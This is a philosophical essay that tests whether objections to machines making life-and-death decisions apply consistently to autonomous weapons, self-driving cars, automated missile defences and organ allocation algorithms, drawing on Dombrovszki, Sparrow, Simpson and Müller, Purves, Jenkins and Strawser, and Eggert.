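# Are Objections to Machine Life-and-Death Decisions Consistent across Weapons, Cars and Medicine?

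## The decisions being compared and how a consistency test works

Machines now take part in several kinds of life-and-death decision. Some weapons can select and attack a target without anyone approving the shot, and missile defences on warships can open fire faster than a crew could give the order. Self-driving cars choose when to brake and which way to swerve. Transplant services use formulas to rank patients waiting for an organ. Philosophers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether a machine should ever decide who lives and who dies, and they have mostly argued about weapons.

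Many of them answer that it never should. Suppose that one person who gives this answer would also ride in a self-driving car. Sooner or later some such car will have a fraction of a second to choose between two movements, one more dangerous for its passenger and the other for a cyclist, and its software will make the choice. On the face of it, that is a machine deciding between lives. So either this person's two views conflict, or there is a difference between the car and the weapon that the word "never" leaves out. ("Decide" implies nothing about minds here. A machine decides when its software, rather than a person, settles which of several outcomes follows.)

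### The four systems

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the US Department of Defense's 2012 definition, which Dombrovszki (2021) starts from in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The machine decides which person, vehicle or building in its area fits the description of a target, and when to fire. People decide beforehand what that description is, where and for how long the weapon may search, and whether to launch it at all. The weapon may kill enemy fighters, as well as civilians whom the software mistakes for fighters or who are near them. Activists told ABC News, in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), that armed drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely. The UN talks ended in Geneva in November 2026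 with an agreement to work on a possible accord until 2028, but without a commitment to binding rules.

The software of a self-driving car controls steering, speed and braking. Almost none of its choices look like life-and-death decisions, but each one, such as how much room to leave a cyclist when a lorry is coming the other way, shifts a little risk from one road user to another. The hard case is the crash trade-off, in which the car cannot avoid all harm and its software must choose whom to expose to more risk. Anderson and Waxman (2015), in *Similar Ethical Dilemmas for Autonomous Weapon Systems and Autonomous Self-Driving Cars*, discuss a car that must either hit a school bus or drive into a wall and probably kill its own occupants. A human driver would have no time to reason about this, and tort law does not require drivers to sacrifice themselves. Programmers, however, can decide months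 ahead what the car will do. Passengers, pedestrians and people in other vehicles may die because of what the engineers, their company and its regulators chose.

The usual example of an automated missile defence is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that navies mount on ships to shoot down incoming missiles. In normal use, an operator identifies the threat and fires. When more missiles arrive than a person can handle, the operator can switch to an automatic mode, in which the computer chooses the targets and shoots. The operator can stop it with another switch. People decide in advance which features of an approaching object, such as its speed and heading, mark it as a threat, and when to turn on the automatic mode. The gun's fire often kills nobody, because missiles have no crew, but it can kill the crew of an attacking aircraft or, if the system errs, people aboard a friendly or civilian one.

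A Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon by the definition above. Dombrovszki avoids this result by sorting weapons according to the operator's place in the "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must carry out at least one step, such as releasing the bomb. With a human on the loop, the system can do everything alone, but a supervisor can veto it. Dombrovszki puts the Phalanx in this second group and counts only weapons that leave humans out of the loop as autonomous. The Pentagon's definition is wider and expressly includes weapons with a supervisor. Anyone who opposes autonomous weapons in this wider sense has to address the ships that would sink without them.

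A medical allocation algorithm makes, or helps make, allocation decisions, which determine who receives scarce care such as an organ or a ventilator. Some of these algorithms are built with machine learning, and others are short formulas. In the United States, a formula uses blood tests to estimate how likely a patient is to die within about three months without a liver transplant, and patients with worse scores generally come first. The algorithm decides the order, but committees of doctors and officials decided earlier what the order should reflect, such as whether the sickest patient or the one with the most years to gain should go first. Patients whose turn does not come in time may die, and some would die under any rule because there are too few organs.

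In all four cases, people set a general policy and the machine applies it to individuals they never had in mind. Nobody at the car company chose that cyclist, and nobody on the committee chose the patient in fourth place. This shared structure makes the comparison tempting.

### In-principle and contingent objections

A contingent objection depends on facts that could change, such as error rates or weak law. If someone opposes autonomous weapons because their sensors cannot tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one, better sensors would remove the objection. An in-principle objection would remain even if the machine performed as well as people or better. The International Committee of the Red Cross makes a similar distinction between objections based on the technology's limits and ethical objections that do not depend on those limits. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity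 Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) uses the committee's report to organise the debate. Anderson and Waxman are on the contingent side, since they think the acceptability of autonomous weapons depends largely on how well they work.

Comparing a contingent objector's verdicts does not reveal much. Imagine a person who will accept any machine that makes fewer fatal mistakes than the people it replaces. She reads that self-driving cars kill half as many people per mile as human drivers do, and that a certain weapon hits civilians three times as often as human soldiers do. (Both figures are invented.) She accepts the cars and rejects the weapon, applying the same rule to both. If the figures were reversed, she would reject the cars and accept the weapon, and she would still be consistent.

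She could still go wrong by demanding better evidence for one machine than for the other. Dombrovszki suspects that many scholars do this. City traffic, with its police hand signals and rule-bending drivers, may be no easier for software to handle than telling soldiers from civilians, yet writers tend to be optimistic about cars and pessimistic about weapons. But Dombrovszki also grants that how safe either machine will be is an empirical question, which has to be answered with data on errors rather than by examining anyone's principles.

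Someone who objects to the weapon in principle cannot appeal to error rates. Even if the weapon, the car, the missile defence and the algorithm all outperform the people they replace, she would still object to the weapon, and she must explain why her objection does not also apply to the car. The test below therefore covers only in-principle objections.

An in-principle objection need not be absolute. It may rest on a pro tanto reason, which always counts but can be outweighed by other reasons. Someone could hold that it always counts against a machine that it chooses whom to kill, and still accept the car because it saves thousands of lives a year. Her different verdicts on cars and weapons would not by themselves show that she is inconsistent. To test that, one has to ask whether she accepts that the reason counts against the car at all, and whether she would let saving the same number of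 lives outweigh it for a weapon.

### Running the test

A consistency test takes the principle behind someone's judgement about one case and applies it to the other cases it covers, to see whether that person accepts the results. The test has four steps.

1. State the principle, in words general enough to reach beyond the case that prompted it.
2. List the cases those words cover, including any that the holder has not thought about.
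3. Compare what the principle implies in each case with what the holder actually believes about it.
4. Where the two conflict, revise a verdict, narrow the principle, or name a relevant difference between the cases.

ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* recommends the dictum "machines shall not decide to kill" as the core of a treaty on robotic weapons. (ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, is a group of scholars who campaign on the issue.) The dictum covers a weapon that hunts soldiers and a missile defence that fires on a crewed aircraft. It covers the car only if choosing the less bad of two crashes amounts to deciding to kill, which is doubtful, and it barely applies to the transplant list. Campaigners also use a wider wording, that machines must not make life-or-death decisions, which covers all four systems. A person who rides in self-driving cars may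 therefore pass the consistency test under the first wording and fail it under the second. Much of the apparent inconsistency in this debate arises because people use the wider wording when they believe only the narrower principle.

Suppose she does hold the wide principle and a conflict appears. She can revise a verdict by withdrawing either her support for the car or her opposition to the weapon, though the test doesn't determine which. She can narrow the principle, perhaps from life-or-death decisions to decisions to kill. Or she can keep both verdicts and point to a difference between the cases that justifies them.

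This back-and-forth is a small instance of what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls made famous. People using it revise their general principles and particular judgements, in light of relevant arguments and theories, until the two agree. Neither automatically takes priority over the other.

Any two cases differ somehow, so pointing to a difference is not enough to show that different verdicts about them are consistent. The difference must matter for a reason that does not depend on those verdicts. *Reflective Equilibrium*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out a stricter version of this demand by the philosopher Norman Daniels, which requires the background theories that support a moral principle to draw on judgements other than the ones that already support the principle. Otherwise the theories add no new support. "Weapons are different because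 war is different" fails in this way if the speaker's only ground for it is that she dislikes the weapon and likes the car. "Weapons are different because their users mean to kill" does better, because nearly everyone thinks murder is worse than careless driving, and thought so before machines could do either.

Critics of Daniels reply that the extra demand is unnecessary, because a principle someone has made up to fit two cases will fail once she tries it on enough others. In practice we can use both checks. Peter Singer's 1972 argument about famine shows how the second one works. Most people would muddy their clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond, but most do not think they must give up luxuries to save a starving child abroad. One might say the difference is that many other people could help the starving child. Singer then puts idle bystanders around the pond, and the duty to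 wade in seems just as strong, so the presence of other possible helpers does not explain the difference. The same test applies to machines. If somebody says that weapons are worse because they make lethal choices all the time and cars only rarely, we can imagine a weapon that fires once in ten years. If the objection to it is just as strong, frequency was not the reason. The comparison includes missile defences and transplant lists for the same purpose, since a distinction fitted to weapons and cars alone may give odd results when applied to them.

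People often judge equivalent cases inconsistently without help, but they can improve. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases, and their first two answers differed in 62% of the pairs. On a second try, participants reduced their inconsistency by an average of 38% when they saw both cases of a pair on one screen, and by 23% when they saw the cases separately. Many conflicts remained, including some that participants had acknowledged. However, the researchers had decided beforehand that the paired cases were equivalent, whereas it is disputed whether the weapons and car cases are.

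### Three distinctions that may separate the cases

Moral philosophers have long relied on three distinctions that have nothing to do with machines, which makes them good candidates for an independent reason.

Intended harm is the aim of an action or a means to that aim. Foreseen harm is a side effect that the agent expects. A dentist and a torturer may both expect pain when they drill a tooth, but only the torturer intends it. One way to tell the two kinds of harm apart is to imagine that the drilling caused no pain. The dentist would be pleased, but the torturer's plan would fail. Many people think intended harm is harder to justify than foreseen harm of the same size.

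When a machine causes the harm, it is not obvious whose intention matters. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, points out that the strongest argument that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity requires the robot itself to do the killing. If the weapon is only a tool with which the people who deploy it kill, the argument has to rely on conventions about what respect demands. It is simpler to consider the intentions of the people who design and deploy a system, since they certainly have some. On that reading, the users of an autonomous weapon intend the deaths of the people they send it to kill, whereas the makers of a self-driving car foresee some crashes but do not want any.

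Another distinction is between doing harm and allowing it. Someone who pushes a swimmer under does harm, while someone who walks past a drowning swimmer without throwing a rope allows it. Both may act wrongly, but most people judge the first more severely. A car that hits a cyclist does harm, whereas a ranking that places a patient fourth in line for three livers allows a disease to kill. Some medical cases are hard to classify, such as taking a ventilator away from one patient to give it to another. This distinction is separate from the previous one, since a relative who withholds a rope in order to inherit intends a death but only allows it.

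A person is liable to be killed if they have lost, through their own conduct or role, the right not to be killed in a given situation. If a man attacks a stranger with a knife, and the stranger can survive only by killing him, the attacker is liable and a passer-by is not. In war, the traditional view treats soldiers on both sides as open to attack and civilians as protected, while some philosophers hold that only those who fight for an unjust cause are liable. Weapons are therefore not necessarily the worst of the three cases, because an autonomous weapon may kill a soldier who had no right not to be killed, whereas the cyclist certainly had that right.

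### The cases side by side

The table compares the four systems on these features and two more: whether the person who dies agreed to the risk or stood to gain from the system, and whether a human can step in. The distinction between doing and allowing has no column because it separates only the transplant list from the other three systems. "Intended" refers to the intentions of the people who build and use the system, and "liable" follows the traditional view of war.

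| System | Death intended? | Victim liable? | Victim consents or benefits? | Human able to intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Yes, for enemy fighters; not for bystanders | Fighters yes, civilians no | No | Only if it has a supervisor |
| Self-driving car | No | No | Passengers both; others may gain from safer roads | Rarely in time |
| Automated missile defence | Not against missiles; possibly against crewed aircraft | Attacking crew yes, others no | Those it defends benefit; those it shoots down do not | Yes, within seconds |
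| Medical allocation algorithm | No | No | Patients usually join the list and hope to gain | Yes, doctors can review or decline |

Four positions differ on which columns matter. Defenders of the parity argument, such as Dombrovszki, hold that weapons, cars and medical systems share the feature people object to, so one must accept or reject them together. Others hold that no machine should decide who lives or dies in any of these settings, often because they accept the right-reasons argument that whoever makes such a decision must act for the right moral reasons, and machines cannot. A third group objects mainly to intentional killing, so they give the first column the most weight, and their objection to weapons need not extend to ordinary driving or transplant lists. A fourth group explains the difference by whether the people at risk consented, whether they stood to benefit and whether they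 share the danger with everyone else.

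## The view that rejecting only weapons is a double standard

Defenders of the parity argument think most people who welcome self-driving cars but want to ban autonomous weapons are inconsistent. They direct this criticism at philosophers as much as campaigners. Dombrovszki gives the fullest version of the argument, which tries to show that almost every objection to the weapons applies equally to the cars.

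1. Each serious objection to autonomous weapons rests on some feature they have, such as the chance of a malfunction or the difficulty of saying who is responsible for what they do.
2. Self-driving cars and other potentially lethal machines, including some medical systems, share that feature.
3. If a feature is reason enough to reject one machine, it is reason enough to reject any other machine that has it, unless the two differ in some morally relevant way.
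4. Nobody has found such a difference.
5. Therefore we must either accept autonomous weapons along with the other machines or reject them all.

Hardly anyone would dispute the third premise, which is only that people should apply their reasons consistently. The argument depends mostly on the second and fourth. The conclusion is also weaker than it may look, since Dombrovszki does not argue in favour of autonomous weapons. Someone who is surer that the weapons are wrong than that the cars are right could accept every premise and reject the cars as well.

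This argument supports accepting the weapons only if it would be wrong to give up the cars, and there is a good case that it would be. Human drivers kill about a million people a year, according to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), so banning much safer cars would lead to many deaths. The same reasoning applies to war. Soldiers kill civilians because they are frightened, exhausted or mistaken about whom they are shooting at, and if a machine would kill fewer, refusing to use it would also lead to avoidable deaths. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller criticized in-principle objections on these grounds in 2023, since they would forbid the weapons even if using them meant fewer civilian casualties.

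### The objections one by one

One of the five objections that Dombrovszki examines is that an army able to fight without risking its own soldiers will start more wars. Dombrovszki replies that gunpowder, steam power and nuclear weapons also gave one side a large temporary advantage, so anyone who objects on this ground should object to nearly all new military technology. Perhaps they should, but the objection would still not extend to self-driving cars, which do not make war more likely. Someone who holds it can consistently oppose autonomous weapons, regret earlier inventions that made war easier, and accept self-driving cars.

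A second worry is that the weapons may malfunction, or that an enemy may hack or steal them. Cars and automated systems for medical diagnosis have the same weaknesses, yet few people want to stop developing either. Dombrovszki even thinks the weapons are safer, because armies would use them only in militarised zones, where a fault would harm only fighters, whereas a faulty car could drive into a crowd. These risks alone cannot be enough to condemn the weapons, since every networked machine can fail or fall into the wrong hands. The claim that the weapons are safer is much less convincing, because armies often fight in towns where people still live, and a hijacked weapon is already armed.

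Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that autonomous weapons could not tell civilians from fighters or judge how much force a situation justifies. Dombrovszki replies that city driving is just as hard, but pedestrians do not normally try to fool cars, whereas people on battlefields try to deceive each other. Dombrovszki concedes in a footnote that this deception happens, but adds that everyone has an interest in keeping fighters and civilians easy to tell apart. Guerrillas who survive by looking like civilians have no such interest, and Dombrovszki lists guerrillas among the hard cases. Even Simpson and Müller (2015), who defend the use of such weapons in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, expect fighters to learn quickly which camouflage works and some of them to hide behind human shields.

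The parallel between weapons and cars is closer than Dombrovszki suggests when the task is judging how much force to use. The paper calls this a computational task, which machines should do better than people. But somebody first has to tell the computer how many civilian lives a destroyed bridge is worth, and reasonable people disagree about that. A car's programmer faces the same kind of problem in deciding how the software should weigh passengers against pedestrians in a crash.

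A person can also demand more proof for weapons than for cars without applying a double standard, because engineers can test a car on the streets where it will drive and count its crashes, but they cannot test a weapon against tricks an enemy has not yet devised. Schwarz and Renic, both members of the scholars' campaign group ICRAC, question the evidence for weapons in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). The paper replies to Heller, who like Dombrovszki suspects that critics hold machines to a standard that human soldiers do not meet. Schwarz and Renic deny that critics need to romanticize soldiers, and they call the insistence that weapons will one day outperform people "an article of faith". They trace one of Heller's figures, a system that identifies weapons with nearly 95% certainty, to a promotional video for a scanner meant for shopping malls and hotels. They also have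 in-principle objections, which are separate from these doubts about the evidence.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser designed the right-reasons argument to rule out only weapons, which is not true of the other four arguments. Dombrovszki replies that it also applies to cars facing trade-offs in a crash, and the three philosophers partly concede this.

### Who is to blame

The remaining objection concerns the responsibility gap, meaning cases in which a machine does harm and it would be unfair to blame anyone for it. Robert Sparrow gave the best-known example in 2007, in which an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes trial, but it is hard to say whom to try when the aircraft flies itself. The designers built a machine that learns and acts in ways they could not foresee. The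 commander who sent it out could not foresee its actions either, and punishing an aircraft makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that armies must not use such weapons, because a just war requires that somebody be responsible for the killing.

When a self-driving car kills a cyclist, the blame could fall on the car, its manufacturer or its owner, much as it could with an autonomous weapon. Yet Dombrovszki observes that philosophers tend to treat the responsibility gap as a reason to ban the weapons, but as a problem to solve so that the cars can go on the road. This is the best part of the case for a double standard, because the same argument appears in both fields, often in nearly the same words.

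The generalisation has exceptions. Ann-Katrien Oimann's survey of the debate about weapons found that some writers deny there is a responsibility gap, some think it can be solved, and others think it cannot. Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, discusses a proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard to allow the weapons only if a person accepts responsibility beforehand for what the weapons do. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) suggests that a group might bear the responsibility collectively, but still recommends prohibiting weapons that leave humans out of the loop, so its objection cannot rest on the gap alone.

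If the gap exists, it may be small in both fields. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who sends out a highly autonomous vehicle without trying to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted exactly what it would do, but she is plainly to blame, whether the vehicle is a car or a drone. Nobody escapes blame for negligence, recklessness or malice because the machine acted on its own. A gap can therefore open only when everyone involved took due care and meant no harm. Königs challenges those who worry about gaps to describe such a case and explain what the machine's autonomy excuses in it. Because the engineer works alone, the example sets aside the difficulty of dividing blame among hundreds of people, which also arises with ordinary machines.

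The philosopher Peter Asaro thinks the parallel fails for a legal reason. In the Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, he points out that a carmaker can accept strict liability, as Volvo intended to do, which means paying for the harm its cars cause whether or not it was at fault. The prospect of lawsuits gives companies a reason to make their cars safer. In war, an army might sue the supplier of a defective weapon, but people wrongly hit have no real legal recourse.

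This is a large practical difference, but it does not save Sparrow's argument. Königs distinguishes deserving blame from owing compensation, and strict liability deals only with compensation. The cyclist's family gets money, but there may still be nobody to blame. If that is the objection to weapons, it applies to cars too. States could meet a different objection, that victims get nothing, by agreeing to compensate people whom their weapons wrongly hit. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly attributes any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions rather than to the technology. The objection therefore applies in principle to both cars and weapons, although current law gives families bereaved on the road far more than those bereaved in a war zone.

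The parity argument applies less well to medical allocation. When a transplant service uses a published formula, the committee that chose the formula can answer for the order of the list, so there is hardly any gap in responsibility.

### Judging weapons by tolerable failure rates

Simpson and Müller propose extending to killer robots the way engineers already deal with unintended deaths. They say that every engineered product has a tolerance level, which is how reliable it ought to be given its cost, its benefits and who suffers when it fails. A bridge might have to last 100 years and carry vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses after rain so heavy that it is expected only once in 300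 years, nobody may be responsible, because the money needed to withstand such rain would have done more good elsewhere.

For some products, a single failure is very little evidence of whether the product is acceptably safe. The malaria drug mefloquine makes some patients hallucinate. Suppose we should tolerate this in at most one patient in a thousand. One hallucinating patient does not show whether the drug meets that standard, so a regulator has to count cases across everyone who takes it. The company may owe that patient compensation even if it did nothing wrong by selling the drug.

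Under this scheme, public authorities decide how reliably a robotic weapon must attack only legitimate targets, engineers build it to that standard, and commanders use it only in the conditions for which it was approved. Anyone who fails to do their part is to blame for the civilians who die as a result. Some civilians may still die when everyone has done their part, and nobody is to blame for those deaths. Simpson and Müller accept this, but argue that such deaths do not make the weapon impermissible, just as they do not make bridges impermissible.

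One objection is that people choose to cross bridges, whereas civilians do not choose to have an enemy's robots overhead. A country that sends robots protects its own soldiers, while civilians on the other side face the malfunctions. Simpson and Müller reply that these civilians are already at war and already endangered by human soldiers, so the risk from robots should be compared with that existing risk. If a force that includes robots is less likely to kill them wrongfully than an all-human force, the civilians gain. Similarly, a dam may burst and drown the villagers below it, but they are still better off if floods would have been more likely to drown them without it.

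The soldiers of country B still gain more than the civilians do, since the soldiers' risk disappears. To show why this need not be unfair, Simpson and Müller consider 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, which gives 40 expected deaths. One policy reduces the expected deaths to 11 but makes the risk five times higher for a million of the people. Another removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, which leaves 10 expected deaths. The first policy endangers some people for the sake of others, while the second makes everyone safer, though not equally so. It would be strange to refuse the second because of that inequality if no fairer policy were available. Simpson and Müller think robots could work like the second policy.

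Simpson and Müller therefore require that the robots pose less risk to civilians than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows. They expect some weapons to meet both conditions, most obviously in the air, underwater and in space, where civilians are rare or easy to identify. Meeting the conditions is not enough, however, because they also take seriously the worry that such weapons could make war too easy to start. Their slogan is "Regulate; don't ban". *Warfare* (2026) also favors limits on use over a pre-emptive ban, partly because some states still refuse to support one.

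The proposal avoids the double standard by treating weapons like other dangerous products, but it is harder to apply to them. The result depends on whether one measures the risk from each strike or from all strikes together. Suppose, using invented figures, that an army carries out 100 strikes and one in ten kills a civilian. A new weapon reduces that to one in 25, but because it also makes strikes quicker and cheaper, the army now carries out 500. The number of strikes that kill a civilian doubles from 10 to 20. The weapon would do very well in a test of single strikes but fail Simpson and Müller's first condition, which concerns the risk from the whole force. Such an increase in strikes is plausible. Schwarz and Renic cite a report on Project Maven, an American targeting system, in which people approve as many as 80 targets in an hour.

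Another difficulty is that the government setting the tolerance level would also fund the army. A drug regulator that approves a dangerous medicine has to answer to the people who take it, but the civilians a weapon endangers usually live in another country and have no say over its regulator. International inspection might help, though armies are reluctant to let outsiders examine their weapons.

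### Will people who trust cars come to want the weapons?

Anderson and Waxman predicted in 2015 that the double standard would fade by itself. They wrote that armies would adopt automated systems if these proved safer and more reliable than human judgement in civilian life. They also expected that generations used to trusting self-driving cars would probably demand "as a moral matter" that similar technology reduce the harms of war. Simpson and Müller expected something similar, comparing the horror of being killed by a robot with people's early reluctance to use self-checkout tills, which familiarity soon overcame.

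The evidence to date gives this prediction little support. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) found that Americans more familiar with AI were keener on self-driving cars and automated surgery, but not on autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses of AI in all nine countries surveyed. The technology is young and the prediction may still come true, but that would not settle the moral question. People might demand the weapons because they had seen that the old objections were inconsistent, or because they had stopped noticing a real difference.

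### How far the argument reaches

The fourth premise, that nobody has found a relevant difference, is the easiest to challenge. Even if all five objections in Dombrovszki's paper were too broad, a narrower one might succeed. For example, someone who condemned torture merely because it causes pain would have to condemn dentistry too. Her reason would be badly stated, but torture would still be wrong. Dombrovszki accepts that some distinguishing feature of the weapons could support a better argument in future. An obvious candidate is that their users intend to kill.

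Defenders of this view can reply that critics have to state the narrower objection before anyone can test it. They can add that an objection based on what machines cannot do will probably apply to cars too, and that one based on deliberate killing will probably apply to rifles, which most critics of autonomous weapons accept. Critics therefore need a reason why automation and deliberate killing are worse together than either is alone. It is less clear that critics must carry the whole burden of proof. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* divides it between the two sides according to the issue, but holds that supporters of a ban have not yet met their share.

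The argument is also weak because it treats each objection separately. Two loan applicants may both have some debt, an irregular income and a missed payment. If one is worse on all three, a bank can consistently reject that applicant and accept the other, even if no single problem would be enough to refuse the loan. Weapons may differ from cars in a similar way. They operate in more hostile surroundings, their victims have less legal recourse, and outsiders know less about how often they fail. The third premise concerns only whether each feature is reason enough by itself, so it does not address a case built from several differences of degree.

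Dombrovszki's method makes those differences look smaller than they are. Dombrovszki assumes that armies follow the rules of just war, and defends this by saying that critics also argue in the abstract and that a ban, too, would depend on states obeying it. That defence is partly fair, but the cars in the comparison drive on real roads, among drivers who break the rules, and comparing them with weapons in a well-conducted war is hardly even-handed. Schwarz and Renic insist on looking at autonomous weapons as armies actually use them.

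Defenders have two good replies to the argument that these differences of degree add up. First, many critics did not present their objections as parts of a larger total. Sparrow thought the responsibility gap was enough to rule the weapons out, and a critic who now says it only adds some weight has given up that argument. Second, each difference could shrink as testing improves and states agree to compensate victims. An objection based on these differences is therefore contingent, and it supports strict regulation or a moratorium better than it supports a permanent ban. Critics who make it should also be able to say roughly what error rates and legal protections would change their minds, because otherwise they could use "it all adds up" to defend any verdict.

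## The view that no machine should decide who lives or dies

Anyone who thinks autonomous weapons and cars must be accepted or rejected together can reject both. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser came close to doing so in 2015, although they had set out to condemn only weapons. They identified something that an autonomous weapon would lack however well it performed, but they could not be sure that cars had it.

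Choosing who lives and who dies is a moral decision, and whoever makes a moral decision should understand what is at stake. If machines cannot understand this, the objection applies equally to a machine that carries a gun, steers a car or ranks patients. This reasoning therefore involves no double standard. It also fits the aversion many people feel to machines making moral decisions of any kind.

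### Judgement that does not fit into rules

The three philosophers first argue that moral judgement is uncodifiable, meaning that no set of rules can fully capture it. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015) sets out the argument roughly as follows.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify that judgement.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
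3. Therefore machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

For the second premise they rely on John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will seem wrong in some cases. For example, the rule that a soldier should not shoot anyone whose hands are raised fails when a raised hand holds a grenade. An exception for grenades fails in turn when the man is trying to hand the grenade over. Jonathan Dancy goes further than McDowell and denies that good moral judgement uses general principles at all, but the premise does not require so radical a view. Even John Stuart Mill, who believed in a single supreme principle, thought that hardly any rule of conduct could do without exceptions.

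A machine without moral judgement might still do what a person with good judgement would do. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser distinguish between empirical mistakes, such as taking a camera for a rifle, practical mistakes, such as firing too late, and moral mistakes, such as giving a civilian's life too little weight. They grant that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and often misreads the scene, and so picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. Over a hundred attacks, using the soldier instead of the machine would mean fifteen more wrongly chosen targets, which is a lot to accept just because the soldier understands morality. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser take this objection seriously, and they intend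 their second argument to apply even to a machine that makes no mistakes.

### The sociopathic soldier

Just war theory traditionally requires a state that goes to war to have a just cause and to act for the right reason. A government that repels an invader only to seize the invader's oilfields has a just cause but the wrong reason. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser extend this requirement to every act of every soldier. To show why motives matter, they borrow an example in which giving flowers to a woman called Mary is generous if done to cheer her up but spiteful if done to make her boyfriend jealous.

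They then imagine a sociopath who takes no pleasure in hurting people but doesn't see the harm an act would cause as a reason against it. When a neighbouring state invades his country, he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers. He follows the rules of war, sparing civilians and never using excessive force, but not for moral reasons. The philosophers argue that if we think it is wrong to send this man to fight, we should think the same of an autonomous weapon, because it can't treat suffering as a reason to hold back either.

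The two main premises of the right-reasons argument are that whoever decides matters of life and death must act for the right moral reasons, and that machines cannot act for reasons at all. On one common theory, acting for a reason means having a belief and a desire that together lead to the action, as when I open the fridge because I want milk and believe there is some inside. On another, it means regarding some fact as counting in favour of the action. The argument's defenders think machines cannot act for reasons on either theory.

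Neither premise mentions weapons. The authors try to exempt cars on the grounds that cars have a peaceful purpose and rarely make lethal choices, but they admit that this may not work. In a passage that Dombrovszki quotes, they call for a high bar for deploying AI that could make morally serious decisions, and add that "it is plausible that no autonomous system could meet this bar."

However, they claim only that there is a strong pro tanto reason against letting machines make such decisions, and they accept that much better performance could outweigh it. One of their examples is a landmine that can tell fighters from civilians. Their argument counts against this mine because it chooses whom to kill without the right reasons, but it doesn't count against an ordinary mine, which makes no choice. They agree that this objection has to be weighed against the benefit of sparing civilians, whom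 ordinary mines kill indiscriminately.

One might reply that armies already contain some sociopaths. The philosophers answer that failing to screen out a few is different from a policy of recruiting them in large numbers, and that using autonomous weapons would be such a policy. This is fair, but the story is persuasive partly because we doubt its assumption that the man will keep to the rules. We suspect that someone so indifferent to suffering would break them once nobody was watching.

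We can remove that suspicion by imagining an equally indifferent woman who runs a transplant waiting list. She likes procedure, cannot change the published ranking, and phones whichever patient comes next. It is much less clear that she wrongs anybody, and some patients might prefer her to a kinder colleague who makes exceptions for people he pities. Someone who rejects machines in every domain must also find her unacceptable, or explain why she is not really deciding anything.

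### Moral receptiveness

In 2023 the philosopher Linda Eggert gave a fuller account of what machines lack, which she calls moral receptiveness, and applied it to both cars and weapons. Moral receptiveness includes the capacity to perceive the moral features of a situation as moral, such as seeing a child on the road as someone with a right not to be hit and not merely as an obstacle. It also includes the capacity to reason about these features when they conflict, even in new kinds of situation. The last part is a desire to get moral decisions right and some unease about getting them wrong.

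Eggert illustrates the reasoning with two cases. Many people think it permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but impermissible to push a man off a footbridge so that his body stops it. Both acts kill one person to save five, and we distinguish them by asking whether the one person's death is a means or a side effect. Eggert doubts that programmers could write this distinction into software, or that a machine could learn it from examples.

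Eggert also considers a machine that only acts as if it had moral duties. She compares this machine to a person locked in a room who answers moral questions by looking them up in a rulebook. The comparison adapts John Searle's thought experiment about a man who produces Chinese sentences without understanding Chinese. The answers may all be correct, but Eggert thinks something is missing, because a moral agent knows that morality rules out some options and cares about that.

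Part of Eggert's argument is about what people owe each other. We would not appoint psychopaths as criminal judges, and parents have a duty to raise children who can reason morally and feel compassion. Eggert argues that we should likewise entrust moral judgements only to agents who are able to want to do the right thing. This is a pro tanto reason against letting machines make decisions about harm, and she thinks its weight depends on the task. It may settle the matter for criminal sentencing, but it has no weight for sorting recycling.

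The unease is the most disputable part of Eggert's argument. *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges critics who reject machines for not being human, including those who think that a decision to kill requires a combatant to suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. Anguish may make a soldier check again or refuse an unlawful order, but it does not help the person she shoots, and a machine built to hold fire whenever it is unsure might protect people just as well. Eggert's argument therefore needs the stronger claim that caring about doing right is valuable in itself, even when it doesn't change who gets hurt.

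### Different rules for cars and weapons

Eggert raises the same objection to autonomous cars and weapons, but she thinks different principles govern the harm each may do. On her view, both sets of principles also differ from those that would apply to a person in the machine's place, even though people are bound by the same principles on the road and in war.

With cars, the difference between machine and person comes from partiality. A driver who could save five strangers only by steering off a cliff is normally permitted to refuse, since morality lets people give their own lives some priority. But governments must treat all citizens' lives as equally valuable, and they regulate how cars are programmed. So it may be wrong to let a car favour its passenger, even if she would have been permitted to favour herself when driving.

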